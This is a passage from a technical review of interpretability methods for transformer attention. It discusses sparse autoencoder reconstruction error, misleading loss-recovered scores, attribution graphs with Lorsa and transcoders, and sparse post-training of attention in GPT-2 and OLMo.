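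The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear error. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear error and 54% when trained on the linear error, and the units from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are modest. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions, since restoring either part of the reconstruction error to the model reduced the prediction error roughly in proportion to the part's size.

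Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but searched for a better set of active units at each token. This reduced total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The result counts against the simplest explanation for the nonlinear error, that the encoder picks the wrong units.

Later work supports the idea that rare features make up much of the linearly predictable part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. Features that are rare in general text can be common in clinical notes, so specialized dictionaries have more chances to learn them. The clinical dictionaries had a smaller error on clinical text, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The general dictionaries had therefore left out structure that sparse units could represent.

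Neither study divides the errors of attention dictionaries in this way. Running the same regression on the errors of Lorsa and an attention output SAE would show whether the error they share is mostly linear. Lorsa's error also includes mistakes in its attention patterns. If it gives a token an attention weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8, everything it moves from that token will be too weak, even if it has a unit for every feature.

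### What a high loss recovered can hide

The percentage of loss recovered depends on the baseline, which for Kissane and colleagues is the model with the layer's output set to zero. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that the dictionary retains four fifths of what the layer does. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| What replaces the attention output | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the unchanged model) | 3.3 |
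| The dictionary's reconstruction | 3.5 |
| The average output over many texts | 3.6 |
| Zero | 4.3 |

The reconstruction recovers $(4.3 - 3.5)/(4.3 - 3.3)$, or 80%, of the loss when measured against an output of zero, but only 33% when measured against the average output. The average output contains no information about the particular text, so most of the 80% comes from restoring a constant that later layers were trained to receive. Later layers never receive an output of zero in normal operation, which can make that baseline very poor. The remaining increase of 0.2 in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 18% on (geometric) average.

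Loss recovered also combines the effects of all of a layer's behaviours into one score. If a common behaviour accounts for 80% of the increase in loss from deleting the layer and a rarer one accounts for the other 20%, a dictionary that misses the rarer one entirely can still score 80%. One example is the apparent lack of units for the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small.

Averages over prompts can mislead in the same way. The AI Safety Camp project *what is the functional role of sae errors* studied how Gemma-2-2B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". A circuit of about 1,000 components, mostly dictionary units, retained 83% of the model's performance on average. But this average included prompts on which the model itself was unsure, where the ratio is unstable. On prompts where the model was confident, the average fell to 53%.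 The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

Other heads can also compensate for what a reconstruction leaves out, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. A reconstruction that loses the name movers' contribution could therefore look almost perfect when judged by its effect on the output, even though it leaves out the main mechanism.

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that autoencoder reconstruction errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another. Errors tend to lie in directions that the model uses, whereas changes in most random directions have little effect on its predictions.

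### The same score from different units

Even a perfect reconstruction does not determine which units the dictionary should contain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for TopK autoencoders with at least two active units, using activations $a v$ that vary only along one direction $v$. The obvious dictionary has a unit along $v$ and another along $-v$. An alternative uses a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and an angle $\theta$:

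$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

When $a$ is positive, both units are active and their $u$ components cancel. When $a$ is negative, the units along $-d_+$ and $-d_-$ do the same. Every angle between 0 and 90 degrees gives a dictionary with no reconstruction error.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations along a direction $v$ using two units, each at 80 degrees to $v$, whose components along a perpendicular direction $u$ cancel. An activation of 2 along $v$ then requires both units to have an activation of 5.8. Deleting both leaves a squared error of 4, but deleting only one leaves a squared error of 33, because the other unit's $u$ component no longer cancels. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that each is essential and related to $u$, which does not occur in the data. A second dictionary could replace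 $u$ with another direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Both dictionaries would have the same L0 and zero error, but the cosine similarity between any unit in one and any unit in the other would be only about 0.03.

An L1 penalty would rule out this solution because its total activation is 11.5 instead of 2, but TopK training has no such penalty. The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

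Training can produce an autoencoder that reconstructs its data well but fails to recover the underlying directions. This happened with three of the four kinds of autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data with known directions, even when all the directions were equally common. One of the three was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number at each token. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among its units.

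### One rule in thousands of pieces

Attention output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit one output direction, so they split copying and succession into many units, as Luger and colleagues object. Unlike the units that represented the order of the names in the indirect object task, each of these units may have a clear meaning, such as "board comes next by induction", but the dictionary no longer contains the rule that connects them.

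An original induction head in GELU-2L uses one OV circuit to copy any token in the vocabulary. Its value vector has 64 entries, and the directions for different tokens overlap within it. A sparse dictionary with one active unit per copied token needs a separate unit for each token.

The difference matters for a token that has no unit. Suppose a head copies any vector in a plane, and its dictionary has one unit for each of three known words. Each unit reads and writes one of the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, with a ReLU on its activation. A fourth word, which never occurred in training, has the direction $(0.5, 0.87)$.

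| Word to copy | Activations of the three units | Dictionary's output | Original head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known word, $(1, 0)$ | 1, 0, 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| New word, $(0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $(0.25, 0.43)$ | $(0.5, 0.87)$ |

The dictionary copies the words it was trained on exactly, but it copies the new word at half strength. If each unit output zero for activations below 0.6, as a JumpReLU unit might, the dictionary would not copy the new word at all. The original head can copy a word without having been trained on it.

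Splitting therefore also creates rare features. Suppose a common behaviour, copying, is active on 5% of tokens. If it were split evenly into one unit for each of 10,000 words, each unit would be active on only one token in 200,000. Real words vary greatly in frequency, so many units would be rarer still. Autoencoders tend to miss rare directions, so an attention dictionary is likely to learn copying for common words and leave copying for rarer words in its error.

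### Cluster sizes without a preferred dimension

Researchers don't yet know how many dimensions of information a typical attention unit moves. Jermyn and colleagues expected two populations, with skip-trigrams needing one dimension and copying needing many. Their multitoken transcoders could show this indirectly, because a behaviour with many dimensions should appear as a large cluster of features with similar head loadings, and a skip-trigram as a small one.

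Researchers grouped the loading vectors with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres, using values of $k$ spanning several orders of magnitude. Cluster sizes followed a power law at every $k$, so small clusters were common and larger ones steadily rarer, with no gap between them. The researchers suggest that attention behaviours form a continuum. Some kinds of induction may copy large parts of the residual stream and others small parts, and there may be generalized skip-trigrams that move a few dimensions.

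Each transcoder covered only one layer, so behaviours spread over several layers could have blurred the clusters. The team repeated the analysis with an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together. This autoencoder has no loading vectors, so they used the length of each feature's decoder block for each head instead. The cluster sizes again followed a power law.

The result is evidence against two sharply separate families, but cluster size measures dimension imprecisely. Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidate induction features that draw mainly on one head in GELU-2L, and that head carries only 64 dimensions. A cluster of 586 features may therefore need no more dimensions than a cluster of 64. Word frequencies also follow a power law, so the number of words common enough to get their own feature could shape the distribution. It would be more direct to measure how many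 dimensions each cluster's output directions span.

Head loadings cannot separate the behaviours of a polysemantic head. The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has three unrelated behaviours. Features for all three would load on that head and fall into one cluster, which would look like one behaviour with many dimensions.

### The answer-selection head

A second head in the same model attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. It seems to be the opposite case, with one behaviour that takes many forms. Luger and colleagues looked at the ordinary texts that activate it most strongly and found no multiple-choice questions in them.

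QK attribution revealed a common pattern. The key features mark some content as relevant, and the query features indicate that the model is about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copies the content at the attended token. In one text the content was the answer to a question, in another it was a label in a function that classifies sentiment, and in a third it came from a dialogue between two speakers. These examples activated entirely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

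The team tested whether the head treats these features alike by passing the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looking for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones marked relevant content in other kinds of text. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights map them to similar vectors. The query side had the same structure. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely related to its "years" features all concerned years.

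Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, since they examined only a handful of examples and "relevant content" is too vague to test on every text. A loose enough template will fit almost anything a copying head does. If they are right, a good decomposition would have one unit here with many input and output dimensions. A dictionary with one output direction per unit would instead have separate units for "say B", "say positive" and so on. Each might get a high interpretability score, but together they would not show that the head applies the same rule every time.

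It is unclear how large such units would have to be. Luger and colleagues think most might need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head, and researchers have little experience interpreting objects that large.

### Operations that span layers

A dictionary for one layer can also reconstruct that layer without error but capture only part of an operation. Suppose heads in layers 4 and 10 each supply half of the same output. Separate dictionaries for each layer can reconstruct both halves perfectly, but they represent the single operation as two unconnected units.

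The main evidence for such operations is a joint autoencoder that Jermyn and colleagues trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which they chose because these layers had the clearest induction heads. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active units as two separate ones, and at equal L0 its normalized error was lower by roughly 0.3.

The comparison depends on how one combines the scores of the separate dictionaries. The team added their L0 values, which is reasonable because both sets of units are active. They also added the two normalized errors and divided by $\sqrt 2$. If the normalized error is the squared error divided by the variance and the layers count equally, the correct combination is the average. Two errors of 0.2 should then combine to 0.2, but the team's formula gives 0.28, which makes the separate dictionaries look worse than they are. Dividing by $\sqrt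 2$ is correct if they divided the squared error by the length of the vectors instead of the squared length.

Evidence from attention outputs would be more convincing, since value vectors show only what heads read. In a short note, Jermyn and colleagues report that adding attention output features that span several layers to their attribution graphs improved the reconstruction at a given L0 and made the graphs somewhat simpler, but they give no numbers. Zhengfu He and colleagues name the same gap as a limitation of Lorsa and suggest a version that covers several layers.

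Unfinished operations may also end up in the reconstruction error. In the Gemma-2-2B verb task, removing the errors of the residual stream dictionaries reduced performance far more than removing those of the attention and MLP dictionaries. Removing the residual stream errors at the last token in all but the last two layers left 13% of performance. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised this to between 75% and 85%. The errors in earlier layers therefore matter largely because the model uses them to compute features that later dictionaries contain.

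According to *what is the functional role of sae errors*, these errors could hold the intermediate steps of a feature that the model builds over several layers. They could equally hold ordinary features that the earlier dictionaries failed to learn. The project tried to distinguish these possibilities with a dictionary shared across layers, but too many of that dictionary's units were dead.

### Regrouping the units

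Splitting may do no harm if researchers group the units afterwards. The separate units keep useful detail, such as which word a head copied, and the group can represent the rule. Multitoken transcoders already make grouping fairly easy for induction, because related features often have nearly identical head loadings.

For a group $G$ of such features, one can even estimate the OV circuit it replaces. Without the ReLU and the biases, the features together apply the matrix

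$$M_G = \sum_{k \in G} d_k\, w_k^\top$$

to the residual stream at the source token, where $w_k$ is a feature's encoder direction and $d_k$ its decoder direction. For the three copying units above, $M_G$ is 1.5 times the identity matrix on the plane. Apart from the factor, this is exactly the rule that the original head applies, and it covers the fourth word as well. If real groups gave matrices close to the original OV circuits, the rule would be recoverable from its pieces.

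Researchers could test whether an induction group generalizes by forming it from features for common words, then measuring how well $M_G$ predicts the original head's output for rare words and invented names. If the prediction is about as good as for common words, splitting induction into word-specific features loses little, but a much worse prediction would mean that the group only describes induction for particular words.

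The grouping rule needs to be tested separately. Grouping features by head loadings would merge the three behaviours of the line-width head, while grouping features that are active on the same texts would split the answer-selection head. Grouping them by similarity after applying the head's query and key weights might handle both. Luger and colleagues suggest applying the existing methods to a few early heads that researchers already understand. They also suggest splitting the line-width head into three separate heads. If this worked, researchers could check the groups against those heads.

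Units could also have several dimensions from the start. Jermyn and colleagues propose multitoken transcoders whose features differ in how many dimensions they change. Training one alongside an ordinary transcoder with the same number of parameters would show whether multidimensional units do better on rare words than groups of features assembled after training.

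## Tracing whole-model circuits through attention units

A model's answer usually depends on many layers in sequence, so a dictionary for one attention layer explains at most one step of the computation. Researchers follow the computation from the prompt to the answer by joining units from different layers into an attribution graph.

### Attention as a fixed wire

In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, the nodes are the token embeddings, the transcoder features active on one prompt, and the logit of a possible next token. Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. To make these effects linear, the method replaces every MLP layer with transcoder features and holds the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values on this prompt. An error node at each layer and token adds back whatever the transcoder misses. The resulting local replacement model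 behaves exactly like the original on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for this prompt, because the errors are different for every input.

Suppose feature $s$ has activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$ at one token, and feature $t$ in a later layer reads direction $w_t$ at the same token or a later one. The edge between them is

$$f_s\; w_t^\top J\, d_s ,$$

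where the matrix $J$ carries a vector from the first feature's token and layer to the second's. It includes every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. It leaves out routes through other MLP layers, because the features there are nodes of their own.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, and building such a graph takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

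Researchers use two scores to judge how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* defines the completeness score as the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the answer. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the embeddings to the answer that passes through no error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If error nodes supply 5% of the influence at each step, only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the influence along a four-step path avoids them.

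Neither score counts attention as unexplained. A frozen head is part of an edge, not an error node, so a graph for the World War II question could score 1 on both measures without showing why the model attended to option B. Freezing attention is still the usual practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes circuit tracing as replacing the MLP layers while keeping the model's own attention.

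### Counting the routes between two features

Frozen attention also hides which heads carried an edge. At each attention layer between two features, information can stay where it is in the residual stream or pass through one of the $H$ heads. Let $M^{\ell,h}$ stand for the operation of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, which moves vectors between tokens along its frozen pattern and applies its OV circuit. Then

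$$J = \prod_{\ell} \Big( I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} M^{\ell,h} \Big),$$

and multiplying out the product over $L$ layers gives $(H+1)^L$ terms, one for each sequence of heads. Computing the product is easy, but listing its terms soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer:

| Attention layers between the features | Sequences of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 2,197 |
| 6 | 4.8 million |
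| 11 | 1.8 trillion |

The table doesn't even distinguish the intermediate tokens each sequence might pass through. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, but they think a search algorithm might find the important routes without listing every route.

Their own solution, which they call checkpointing, is to place nodes at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so in GPT-2 Small at most 12 heads can contribute to it. A route through heads in several layers becomes a chain of edges, and researchers can inspect the feature at each node along the chain. Several heads in the same layer may still contribute to one edge in parallel.

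### Four kinds of checkpoint

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues built recursive direct feature attribution, which could trace through attention layers one at a time but not through MLP layers.

Transcoders can fill that gap. Jermyn and colleagues added attention output SAEs to graphs made from cross-layer transcoders. This gave each movement of information its own node at a particular layer and token, with example texts to help interpret it. They found this "moderately useful", though less so than they had expected. The attention units often resembled features already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for instance, a graph with a "Sally" feature on the name and a "say Sally" feature at the end gains little from another node for copying "Sally", and it still doesn't show why the heads attended to that token.

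Multitoken transcoders, which move each feature with a fixed mixture of one layer's heads, also limit an edge to a single attention layer. They can imitate an MLP layer as well, which Jermyn and colleagues saw as a way to simplify circuits, because one feature could represent both moving and transforming information.

Kamath and colleagues experimented with both methods but chose autoencoders on the residual stream in July 2025. An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts, which pass through attention, the MLP layer and the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over heads:

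$$\sum_{h} f_s f_t\; \big( d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s \big)\, A_{ij}^h .$$

Here $j$ is the source token and $i$ is the destination token. The autoencoder's encoder does not appear in the formula because it is only used to determine which features are active.

Each term is a head loading, which here belongs to an edge on one prompt rather than to a feature, as it does in a multitoken transcoder. Suppose the source feature has activation 2 and the target 1.5. Head A's OV circuit connects their directions with strength 0.6, and its attention weight is 0.8, so its loading is $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 1.44$. Head B has a strength of 0.5 but an attention weight of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.15. A researcher would therefore look at head A first and use QK attribution to learn why it attended from $i$ to $j$.

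Head loadings can also show that a group of edges represents a single operation. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph, many edges ran from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most of them connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same few heads carried nearly all the strong ones.

### Why errors build up

Kamath and colleagues chose the residual stream because of reconstruction error. In a graph made from attention units and transcoders, the residual stream at a late layer is the sum of the embeddings and everything the earlier layers wrote, so it includes every earlier dictionary's error. They found that with the other two methods the total error was larger and error nodes dominated the attributions, but they do not say by how much.

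Reconstruction errors do the most damage where layers cancel each other's outputs. Suppose one layer writes 10 along some direction and a later layer writes −10, which cancels it. If their dictionaries reconstruct these outputs as 9 and −9.5, the features sum to −0.5 where the model has 0, and the error nodes must supply the remaining 0.5. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream after the later layer would have nothing to reconstruct along that direction.

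Residual stream features also have drawbacks. An MLP transcoder connects each feature's activation to the layer's output through a fixed linear map, whereas attribution between residual stream features has to use the original MLP's slope at one particular input. That slope can differ on another prompt, or even after a large change to the same prompt. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their edges may therefore be uninterpretable or hold only locally. The graph also needs a new node at every layer for a feature that merely stays in the residual stream.

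### Complete replacement models

The OpenMOSS team replaced the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa. After the two-layer trial by He and colleagues, the team's report *Bridging the Attention Gap* (February 12, 2026) introduced complete replacement models for larger networks.

Because each Lorsa head is a node, no original head remains inside an edge. If a feature $s$ is active at token $j$, its contribution to a Lorsa head at token $i$ is

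$$A_{ij}\, f_s(j)\,(w_v \cdot d_s),$$

and the Lorsa head in turn contributes $z_i\,(w_o \cdot w_t)$ to a later feature $t$ at the same token, apart from normalization. Information moves between tokens only on its way into a Lorsa node.

The "Potter" head from the earlier example illustrates both steps. Suppose a "Potter" feature has activation 2 and an overlap of 1.5 with the head's value vector. With an attention weight of 0.8, it contributes $0.8 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 2.4$ to the head, whose total activation is 2.3. If a later "say Potter" feature has an overlap of 0.5 with the head's output direction, it receives $2.3 \times 0.5 = 1.15$ from the head.

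Anyone can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Triangles represent Lorsa heads, and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle opens a page of texts on which the head is active, showing the source tokens that contributed to its activation. A separate panel lists the individual features and query–key feature pairs that most affected the attention score. A feature's individual, or marginal, contribution is the sum over all its pairs, like the row and column sums in the "Aunt Mary Sue" table.

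*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) illustrates the release with a familiar example, in which the model has to get from Dallas to the state capital, Austin. The model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, and information from the token "Dallas" has to reach the end of the prompt. In a graph with frozen attention, a single edge can cover that transfer and sum the effects of every head along the way. In the new version of the graph, Lorsa nodes mark where the transfer happens, and each comes with a list of features that explain its attention.

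Adding Lorsa heads as nodes makes the graph much larger. Neuronpedia's 28 Lorsa layers each have 64 active heads per token, so a ten-token prompt has nearly 18,000 active heads before any pruning.

Lin and colleagues' announcement gives no error or faithfulness scores. These matter more here than for other graphs because Lorsa's errors are generally larger than an SAE's, so the build-up of errors that deterred Anthropic's team could be worse. Comparing the scores directly with those of older graphs would still be unfair, because a complete replacement model's score includes attention errors that freezing the heads hides. The model could therefore get a lower replacement score than an MLP-only graph of the same prompt while explaining more of the computation.

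Even a low error would not show that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread warns that a model of a computation can have interpretable units and accurate outputs but work by a different mechanism, which may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. For example, an original head might attend to "Sue" because the preceding token was "Mary", and its Lorsa counterpart because "Sue" is an aunt's name. The two would agree on most texts about Aunt Mary Sue but differ on a text where only one of these conditions holds.

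According to the same note, the mechanisms can diverge only so far, because each replacement imitates a single layer and has to match the model's real activations after that layer. Graphs made from residual stream autoencoders avoid this risk of divergence for attention because they use the original heads' weights. To test a complete replacement model, researchers would have to change the features that supposedly determine where a Lorsa head attends and check whether the original heads' attention changes as the graph predicts.

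### Making the model's own attention sparse

All these methods look for a simpler description of a model without changing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) instead trains an existing model further until its attention is simple.

Their method adds an on/off gate to every pair of tokens in every head:

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

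The function $\sigma$ turns the product of query and key into the probability that the gate is open. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a target. A multiplier enforces this limit by giving prediction more weight when the error is above the target and less when it is below.

The remaining weights are not scaled up to add to one, so an idle head can attend to nothing instead of to the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped sharply after the first three layers and was about zero from layer 5 on.

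| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target for prediction error | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Token pairs with an open gate | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their loss targets. These targets allow a small increase over the original loss, although Draye and colleagues write in the abstract that the method retains it. The increase lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. The sparse OLMo largely kept its performance on a set of standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with a context of 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model retrieved hidden information about as often as a dense version. The sparse version's accuracies were 0.919 and 0.922, and the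 dense version's were 0.918 and 0.925.

To measure circuit size, the team ranked heads by their effect on the answer and counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the logit difference. For copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed nine, most of which looked like typical induction heads. Across the indirect object task and others, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

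The second range is less impressive than it looks because post-training had already left only about one in 450 connections open in GPT-2 and about one in 230 in OLMo. The circuits shrank by a smaller factor, so they take up a larger share of the remaining connections. The drop in the number of heads is smaller but more informative about how the computation is organized.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured each head's contribution to an edge by computing the edge with and without that head. This avoids listing every route, although a route through two heads counts towards both. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model. Most pairs have closed gates and need no calculation, so the time per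 graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

One of these graphs covers the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". It has three groups of features, for "opposite", for "large" and for bracketed tokens, along with the logit of "small". The "large" features connect directly to that logit. Accounting for 80% of this connection takes more than 40 heads in the original model but only five, all in late layers, in the sparse model. Each of these five heads reads from the token "large" and writes at the end of the prompt, and they work in parallel rather than in chains.

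The team then traced what determined where these five heads attended. Features for bracketed tokens most influenced the queries, and "opposite" and "large" features most influenced the keys. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the antonym example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the match is loose because in Haiku the feature for opposites was on the query side.

A sparse model's circuit may differ from the original model's. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for the indirect object and number-comparison tasks, 40% to 50% were the same in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. The individual connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The team does not see this as a failure, since the aim is to reorganize the computation. But explaining the original model still requires a method that leaves it unchanged,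 though a developer willing to deploy the sparse version can study that version directly.

Closing gates limits where a head attends, but the head can still carry many kinds of information through the gates that stay open. A sparse head can therefore be polysemantic, and several sparse heads can share one attention unit. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with ones that limit superposition. They also suggest training with sparse attention from the start, which might lead to entirely different circuits.
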